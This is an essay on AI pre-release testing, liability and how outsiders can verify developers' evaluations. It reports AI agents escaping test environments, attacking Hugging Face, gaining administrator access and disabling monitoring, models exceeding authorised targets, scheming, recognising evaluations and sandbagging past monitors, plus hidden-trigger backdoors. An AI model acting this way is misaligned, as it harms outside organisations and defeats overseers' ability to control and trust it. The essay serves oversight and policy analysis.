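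A developer that doubles its testing also doubles the opportunities for this kind of accident, unless it makes each run safer. AISI has since changed its security and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error still put the models further inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended. This time the error made the test easier but didn't endanger outsiders.

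### What companies commit to doing with the results

Accurate test results are of little use if the company has not decided what to do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

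Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by adopting existing practices.

Most frameworks scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. This matters because both OpenAI and AISI built their tests of Astra around failures they had already seen. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which leaves it free not to take them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was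 also zero.

California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague promises in a framework will make violations harder to prove.

These grades have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and a company's practice may be better or worse. They also checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. They based their criteria on a proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write, and different criteria would have given different scores. Some of the frameworks have changed since, including Google DeepMind's. Still, whatever the right percentage is, any reader can check in the documents that measurable limits are missing.

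### Mistakes, weak effort, selective reporting and deceit

A misleading result can come from a mistake rather than dishonesty. Mistakes by both companies and public institutes are common in the public record. For example, OpenAI configured its health evaluations incorrectly, and AISI made a setup error in Zero Energy.

Tests can also miss abilities because testers make too little effort to draw them out. This problem is well documented, and it affects outside testers too. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Gooding adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own investigation, OpenAI gave Astra source code, research tools and up to 64 assisting agents, and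 the model broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it might have put Astra in a lower risk category.

There is also evidence of selective reporting. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Gooding points out that the announcement left out AISI's findings, though the system card included them. OpenAI did not conceal the findings, but a customer who read only the announcement would have got too favourable an impression of the model.

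None of these cases shows a company knowingly publishing a false result. That is limited reassurance, because an outsider who sees only a published score cannot tell whether it was invented.

### Faults that developers found themselves

Developers have also found and published serious problems in their own models. Almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level. It later confirmed this with its own investigation. Publishing a dangerous cyber result could also advertise a model's skill to security customers, but that motive is less likely to explain OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, or its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overstepping.

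Outside evaluators may lack the time or conditions to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning at high volume for two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

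## Should developers test more than approval requires?

Suppose Congress makes approval compulsory and a developer's new model passes the official test. The developer could release the model that day or spend more time and money looking for faults that officials did not test for. Supporters of extra testing cite what developers know and the people a missed fault would harm, while critics cite the cost and the accidents that testing has already caused.

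### Why a developer might go further

A developer can start testing months before any official sees the model, and its staff know how they trained it and which product it will go into. Officials would struggle to match this access and knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the US government lacks technical expertise in AI. They also expect dangerous tendencies to appear during training, when such tendencies are hardest to measure. Usually only the developer can look for them at that stage.

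Knowing a model well does not guarantee that a developer will run the right tests, though. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. In November 2026 it agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer's inside knowledge is a good reason for it to test early, but it does not justify leaving out outside testers.

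Official standards also become outdated. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its supporters chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next major model, o1, improved largely because OpenAI trained it to reason and gave it more computing time for each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it beat many leading models at coding.

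Some would prefer to regulate companies rather than individual models, for example companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Such a rule would cover OpenAI however it trained its next model. Someone would still have to keep the tests up to date, and the developer is likely to be the first to notice when they are no longer adequate for a new model.

Another argument is that a company that creates a danger and expects to profit from the product should, in fairness, pay to find the danger. In its November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A developer could rightly answer that criminals who misuse a model and businesses that install it carelessly share the blame, but OpenAI's agents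 attacked Hugging Face without any criminal or customer asking them to.

Engineers often add that faults are cheaper to fix before release. This is less clear for AI models than for cars, which a manufacturer has to recall one by one. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. The argument is much stronger when a developer cannot undo a release or its effects. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back, and withdrawing a chatbot does not help people it has already harmed.

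### A test worth running, but not for the company

A company may still have a financial reason not to test. In an invented example, a model has a 2 per cent chance of having a serious fault that would cause a $500 million loss. An extra test would catch half of such faults, and the developer would fix any it caught. The expected benefit of the test is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million. If the test costs $2 million, society gains $3 million on average.

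The calculation changes if the developer would bear only a fifth of the loss, through compensation, fines and lost customers, and users and other companies would bear the rest. The developer's expected benefit from the test would then be $1 million, which is $1 million less than the test costs, so even a fairly responsible company might skip it.

The table changes one assumption, the developer's share of the loss.

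| Developer's share of the loss | Expected benefit to the developer | Developer's result after paying for the test | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25 million | −$1.75 million | +$3 million |
| 20% | $1 million | −$1 million | +$3 million |
| 40% | $2 million | $0 | +$3 million |
| 60% | $3 million | +$1 million | +$3 million |

The test costs $2 million and benefits society by $5 million, so the developer breaks even if it receives 40 per cent of that benefit. If it receives less, a company that looks only at its own finances will not run the test voluntarily. Such a company will more readily test for faults that drive away customers than for faults that hurt strangers. A government can change this by requiring the test or by making the company pay for more of the harm that faults cause.

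Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has made a similar point about real companies. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes her as doubting that anyone will deal with the coming risks without measures that "actually change the incentives that companies face".

Nobody knows what share of the losses from a bad release developers bear. They already run many tests that no law requires, which suggests that they expect to lose something. If customers and investors left after a scandal, a company could lose more money than a court would order it to pay.

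### The costs of testing more

A $2 million test is a small expense for the largest developers, but it could ruin a start-up. Extra testing could therefore be expected only of big companies. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. For a company just over either threshold, the test would cost at most 0.4 per cent of that revenue or budget. The weakness of this approach is that a small company can still pose a serious risk by adapting a powerful open-weight model.

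Delaying a model's release may be a bigger drawback of extra testing than the expense of the test itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that wide access to AI helps society build defences against it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison is reasonable for faults that people can notice and adapt to. But seat belts became standard only after decades of deaths, and society may not have decades to adapt to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

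Extra tests can also duplicate official ones. In a letter about California's AI rules, OpenAI (2025) argued that national bodies can run reviews "that a state simply cannot do", because some need secret information and national security expertise. The company was objecting to separate state requirements, but the same concern applies to a developer that repeats a government test.

In the invented example, suppose an official test has already caught half of the serious faults, leaving a 1 per cent chance that one remains. If the developer's test would catch only the same faults, it adds nothing. If it would catch half of the remaining faults, it is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, which still exceeds its $2 million cost. Extra spending therefore benefits a developer most when it pays for tests of things officials do not cover.

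Extra testing can also give false reassurance. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators used on financial institutions. The tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers can likewise miss dangers nobody has imagined. But official approval can create the same false confidence, perhaps more, because the public may take it as a guarantee. Developers can limit the problem by publishing what they did not test as well as what they did.

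Testing can also cause harm directly, as the escapes of 2026 showed, and a developer should include this risk in the cost of a test. If the $2 million test had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $400 million accident, the risk would add $4 million. The total of $6 million would exceed the $5 million benefit, so the developer would need to make the test safer before running it.

Finally, a careful company may lose ground to rivals that test less. OpenAI said in its letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from those laws. Carpenter and Ezell offer some contrary evidence from medicine. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. Drug companies had a strong reason to meet that standard because they wanted to sell in the American market, but an AI developer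 that gives its weights away does not have that reason.

### Why not put every useful test in the licence?

Some people object to voluntary testing because rivals can skip it. They argue that if a test is worth running, the law should require every company to run it, so that careful companies are not put at a disadvantage. They often cite as a model the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale in the United States. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for a similar system for AI.

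Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examined what is needed for what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would, so companies test more than they otherwise might. A company with more products on the way also wants the regulator to trust it, so it has a reason to be careful even when a rule is vague.

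The two researchers found that this arrangement depends on conditions that the drug industry largely meets and frontier AI often does not.

| What approval needs | How medicines meet it | How frontier AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The regulator examines a particular molecule | Extra training or new tools can change the risk, so it is hard to say what counts as a new model |
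| Companies the regulator can identify | Each application has a known sponsor | The leading developers are well known; companies that adapt or deploy their models are harder to track |
| Tests that measure the main risks | Researchers have decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Nobody has a full list of the dangers or reliable probabilities for them |
| Tests the regulator can observe | The regulator follows the trials and receives detailed results | Developers hold much of the information and record it inconsistently |
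| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers rarely deal in unapproved drugs | Data centres could detect large training runs; smaller changes and work abroad are harder to see |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the second condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for an agency to manage. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A drug regulator can count liver injuries among thousands of patients, but an AI regulator has no equivalent measure of whether a model might one day deceive the people supervising it.

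Regulators also need enough staff to enforce the rules. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish the research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research after five years.

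The FDA's current system developed in stages. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no general power to stop new ones from reaching the market. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that a drug works. Regulators relied on methods scientists had developed elsewhere, including phased trials from cancer research.

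This history suggests that the demand for a complete licence cannot be fully met, because a legislature can only require a test that someone has already invented and tried. In AI, that someone is often the developer. Once a test works reliably, leaving it voluntary mainly rewards the companies that skip it, so a regulator should consider making it compulsory. Developers should keep trying tests that are too new or too uncertain for the law to set a pass mark.

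Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually has a serious weakness, because the worst failures may create conditions that are hard to escape. For such dangers, Congress has a good case for requiring imperfect tests now and improving them later.

### Does approval protect a company in court?

The law partly determines how much of a loss the developer bears. In most American product-liability cases, a company can use its compliance with safety regulations as evidence that it took care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Compliance is a full defence mainly when a statute makes it one or when federal law overrides the state law behind the claim (pre-emption).

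The Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval did not protect a drug company from liability. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned about the danger, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. The court upheld the verdict by six votes to three because Wyeth could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA. It added that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers had better information about their own products.

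A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), approval did protect the manufacturer. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. A 1976 law stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from, or add to, federal ones. The court held, eight to one, that this law blocked Riegel's claims, including one for negligent testing, because the FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review. These reviews took an average of 1,200 hours. In 1996, the court had refused similar protection for a device that went through a simpler check, which took an average of 20 hours.

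A developer covered by the *Wyeth* approach would still have reason to test further after approval, because it could have to pay for a fault that officials missed. The *Riegel* approach would weaken that incentive. If approval reduced the developer's share of the loss from 20 to 5 per cent, the $2 million test would be worth only $250,000 to the company. The company would still have to worry about its customers and its regulator, and people could sue it for breaking the federal rules.

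Which approach would apply to AI depends on what Congress writes. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts, but the firm's description does not mention injury claims. It is also unclear whether the Senate draft Stan described would affect them. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release a model if the NSA missed its deadline, and it would be hard to justify *Riegel*-style protection for a model that nobody had finished reviewing.

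Courts are still deciding how product liability applies to AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful.

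### When test results become evidence

Testing leaves records that an injured person can use to argue that a company knew about a fault. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that it is better not to have internal safety warnings on file. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of suppressing such warnings.

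But a company can also be sued for testing too little. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who says the chatbot drew him into a mental health crisis, blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). His claims, like Florida's, are allegations.

A company that finds and fixes a fault has useful evidence of care, but ignoring a known fault probably worsens its legal position. Fear of written findings should therefore discourage testing most at companies that do not expect to act on the results. It may also deter more responsible companies from studying problems they do not yet know how to fix, such as agents that exceed their instructions.

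### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models more than any product it has released. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments and did not follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

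The state makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and allowing agents into other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

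OpenAI says that since the attack it has worked openly to understand and address the problem. A spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

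Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. That would be risky, because California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The fines might not change a large company's calculations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, a fifth of the cost of the test in the invented example. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. In either case, court orders and the surrender of profits may matter more.

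The effect on testing also depends on what a court decides OpenAI did wrong. A ruling against removing safeguards during experiments would discourage useful capability tests. But the complaint also objects to the weak test environment and poor oversight, and a ruling on those grounds would give developers a reason to contain and monitor their tests better.

Companies can protect themselves against the claim about misleading statements either by testing as they promised or by promising less. California's SB 53 creates the same choice, because since January 2026 it has required major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

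### Protection in return for compliance

Some lawmakers have proposed protecting developers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model. US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from some claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI, provided the developers publish technical information about their models.

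Such protection gives a company a reason to meet the conditions but less reason to exceed them. In the invented example, a developer that bore 60 per cent of the loss would run the extra test. If certification cut its share to 20 per cent, it would be better off financially stopping at the certified standard.

A partial defence against liability can preserve more of the incentive to run extra tests. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product went through federal pre-market approval. An injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the approval standards were inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information from the agency. The first exception gives companies a reason to look beyond a weak standard. The second can discourage testing, because a company that never runs a test has no result to withhold. Lawmakers could deal with this by protecting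 only developers that can show they also looked for dangers outside the official list.

Liability protection could also cover incident reports instead of products. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the president's Super Intelligence Force asked agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account needs confirmation. If the account is right, companies would risk less by telling regulators about an incident, but the policy would not directly reward a test that prevented one.

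Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This might help companies such as Hugging Face, which can be harmed by a model they never agreed to use. If the law raised a developer's share of the loss from 20 to 40 per cent, the $2 million test would pay for itself, and no official would need to identify the fault in advance.

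## How can an outsider check tests that the developer ran?

Suppose a developer releases a model with this statement: "We asked the model for help with a cyberattack 1,000 times, and it gave harmful help 3 times. Our limit is fewer than 10, so the model is safe to release." The statement is invented, but system cards contain many like it. An outsider who wanted to check it would have to answer five questions:

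1. Did the developer run the test?
2. Did it run the test properly?
3. Did it report all the results?
4. Did it release the model that it tested?
5. Do the results support the conclusion?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. For example, a developer could run an honest, careful test on a checkpoint that no customer ever uses. Ordinary readers can rarely answer any of the five. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom includes the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want independent experts with access to confidential material to verify developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards.

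### Did the developer run the test?

The basic evidence is a log that records the prompt, the reply, the grade, the time and the exact version of the model for each attempt. The verifier needs the raw log, because a summary could hide gaps. A test with 1,000 attempts should have 1,000 entries and should have used a matching amount of computing time. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also see records of how a company allocates its computing power. These records are useful because the people who keep them often didn't run the test.

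A developer could edit a test log afterwards, but a cryptographic hash makes this easy to detect. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The developer can send the verifier the log's hash on the day of the test and keep the log itself private. When the verifier later receives the log, it can recalculate the hash to check that the log hasn't changed. The hash does not prove that the original entries were genuine.

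Watching the test gives stronger evidence, because the verifier sees the replies arrive. But it takes a lot of the verifier's time, and staff may be more careful than usual when someone is observing them.

Verifiers can also interview the engineers separately about which tests they ran and what went wrong. If an engineer mentions an abandoned run, the verifier can look for it in the logs. But memories are unreliable and employees may worry about their jobs, so interviews work better as leads than as proof. Apollo Research accepted a rule along these lines when it agreed in November to assess models inside OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

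### Did it run the test properly?

A verifier needs a detailed description of a test before judging its quality. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to give enough detail for readers to judge whether a test measures what the evaluators claim it does and whether its conditions reflect real use. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, adds items such as who the auditors were, what resources they had and who reviewed their work.

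Researchers can use such a standard as a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied one, called STREAM, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see which details of their chemical and biological tests the companies had included. A complete report can still describe a weak test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities can lead assessors to design their work inconsistently.

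Agents need closer inspection than chatbots. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the verifier has to read the whole record of what an agent did, because the final outcome doesn't reveal shortcuts. In the invented cyber test, the agent's browser might have crashed in 300 of the 1,000 attempts, and a simple count of harmful results would treat every crash as a safe reply. People can't read all the records that agents produce, so evaluators use other AI models to search them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this and acknowledged that the method had limitations and biases.

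The verifier should check the grading too. Suppose the developer's automated grader marked 3 of the 1,000 replies as harmful. A verifier regrades 200 of the other 997 and finds 2 more. If the rest are similar, the grader missed about 10 harmful replies, and the true total is about 13, which is over the limit. An estimate based on two replies is very uncertain, but it would justify regrading all 1,000 replies.

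Another problem is that a model may have seen a test during training. To check for this, the verifier writes new, secret questions of the same kind and compares the scores. If a model gets 92 per cent on the published questions and 78 per cent on the secret ones, it may have learned the published answers, or the secret questions may be harder. To help tell which, the verifier can give both sets to an older model trained before either existed. If the older model scores about the same on both, the secret questions are probably not harder.

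The evaluator's questions are hard to keep secret because the model usually runs on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. An evaluator who can't prevent this should use each question in only one test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a problem of "mutual privacy", because the evaluator has to protect its questions and the developer has to protect its model.

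### Repeating a sample of the results

The most direct check is to rerun the tests, but a system card can contain hundreds of results. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars. A verifier will therefore usually rerun only a sample of the tests.

Suppose a system card has 200 results, of which 10 are wrong, and repeating a wrong result always exposes it. A verifier chooses 20 results at random to repeat. The chance that the first is correct is 190/200, the chance that the next is also correct is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 34 per cent chance of missing every error, so the verifier has a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. The verifier would need to repeat 51 results to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

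| Wrong results out of 200 | Results repeated at random | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 10 | 51 | 95% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1 | 51 | 26% |
| 1 | 190 | 95% |

Repeating a random sample of tests often catches widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single false result. A dishonest company might only need to falsify the result that decides the release, so verifiers favor such results when choosing what to repeat.

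For example, suppose 20 of the 200 results decide whether the company can release the model. A verifier who can repeat only 51 tests could repeat those 20, plus 31 of the other 180 chosen at random. The verifier would then be certain to find a single error among the 20 decisive results, whereas a purely random sample of 51 would find it about a quarter of the time. The chance of finding a single error among the other 180 falls from 26 to 17 per cent. The verifier still needs the random checks, because a developer that knew which results would be checked could be careless with the others. For the same reason, the developer should hand over all 200 results before it learns which ones the verifier has chosen.

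In practice, a repeat does not always expose a wrong result. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time, two honestly run tests of 400 attempts each could easily give 4 and 6 per cent, so the verifier has to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as an error. If a repeat exposes a wrong result only half the time, 20 random repeats have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors, down from 66 per cent. A repeat can also reproduce a fault in the test itself, such as a grader that overlooks certain harmful replies.

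To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs access to the same model with the same settings, even after the developer has replaced that model with a newer one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access also makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs.

### Did it report all the results?

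A developer can mislead people with true results if it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose the model in the invented example gives harmful help in an average of 12 of every 1,000 attempts, which is over the limit of fewer than 10. A single run of 1,000 attempts has about a 24 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs the test five times, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one run passes, and the developer can publish only that run without falsifying anything.

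Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their trials in advance. Before the test, an AI developer could give the verifier a dated plan that lists the prompts, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the limit. The scoring rule can matter a great deal, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as a broken test environment. The verifier can accept a change if the developer records it, with the reason, before seeing the new results.

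Even with a test plan, a developer can test privately until it knows that the model will pass the official test. To detect this, the verifier needs a list of every evaluation run on the model. The list should preferably come from the system that schedules computing jobs, because the team that wrote the system card could leave a run off its own list, by accident or on purpose.

A formal statement from the company is a weaker substitute, because the outsider still has to trust the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR one in 2025, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such statements take little effort to produce, and signing a false one is riskier for a company than staying silent.

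A developer can also leave out a whole set of test conditions. If it publishes only results with the safeguards on, the model may look less dangerous than it would be after someone bypasses them. The invented statement about cyberattacks doesn't specify whether the filters were on, so a verifier would need to ask for results with the filters on and off.

### Did it release the model that it tested?

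Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the version Anthropic later released. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released version schemed half as often when testers gave it no particular goal, but that there was no significant change when they pushed it strongly towards a goal. Apollo had recommended against deploying the model, and is still unsure whether that advice was right or too cautious.

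Longer testing can widen the gap between the version being tested and the developer's latest version. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in that time.

The simplest check is for the verifier to calculate a hash of the file that holds the model's weights during the test, do the same for the file in use after release, and compare the two. Hashing a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. If the hashes match, the files are identical. A mismatch may still be harmless, because compressing the weights to make a model cheaper to run also changes the hash.

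The verifier has to see the developer's servers load that file, since the developer could keep the approved copy in storage and give customers something else. The verifier should also record hashes of the system prompt and the filter settings, because the weights are only part of the product. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a verifier who checked only the weights might not be able to tell them apart.

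An outsider who can't see the files can statistically compare the outputs of the tested and released versions. If the tested version refuses 80 per cent of a set of borderline requests and the released version refuses 60 per cent, the outsider needs to send about 80 requests to each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the released version refuses 76 per cent, the outsider needs to send about 1,700 requests to each for the same chance.

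The comparison is more sensitive if the verifier can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. But companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design. The comparison also can't prove that two models are identical, however many prompts the verifier tries, because one of them could have a hidden trigger phrase and behave normally until someone used it.

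Secure hardware can provide evidence of what ran. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a chip, calculates the hash of the program and model that it loads, then signs the result with a key that the chip's owner can't extract. An outside verifier can check the signature without seeing the weights. The enclave can also hide the verifier's test questions from the developer. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs some way to confirm that customers' requests go to the same machines.

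A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. For a given prompt, the developer can prove that a reply came from those weights without revealing them. Producing the proof takes much more computing than producing the reply, so a verifier would ask for proofs of only some replies, chosen after the developer has sent them. If the developer secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, 299 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The proofs do not show that the committed model is safe.

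Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, a hash that the verifier calculates on the developer's premises, together with a comparison of outputs, is a more realistic check.

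### Do the results support the conclusion?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A verifier has to decide how far a company's claims can go beyond those scores.

In the invented example, 3 harmful replies in 1,000 attempts give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.8 per cent. If the developer ran the test properly and left nothing out, this supports the claim that the model gives harmful help less than 1 per cent of the time on prompts like these. To show that the model is safe to release, the developer would also have to explain why 1 per cent is low enough and why its prompts resemble what real attackers would try.

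Outsiders can more easily verify that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what the model can do. After a failed test, a better prompt or tool might still bring out the ability. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said more broadly that it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the tested settings.

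Splitting a conclusion into separate claims can help keep it within what the evidence supports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developer aligns and controls it or its successors.

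| Claim | What a verifier could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, reward signals, checkpoints and the company's response to warning signs | A reward may have effects that nobody anticipated |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Test designs, full transcripts and the verifier's own tests | The model may recognise the tests |
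| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use and alerts from monitoring | A single missed attempt would make the claim false |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Trials in which testers tell a model to evade the monitors | The model may find a method that the trials did not cover |

Setting out the claims separately shows how they depend on each other. For example, a clean record of internal use is good evidence only if the monitors would have detected an attempt. OpenAI's monitors missed most cases when the company told Astra to score badly on purpose.

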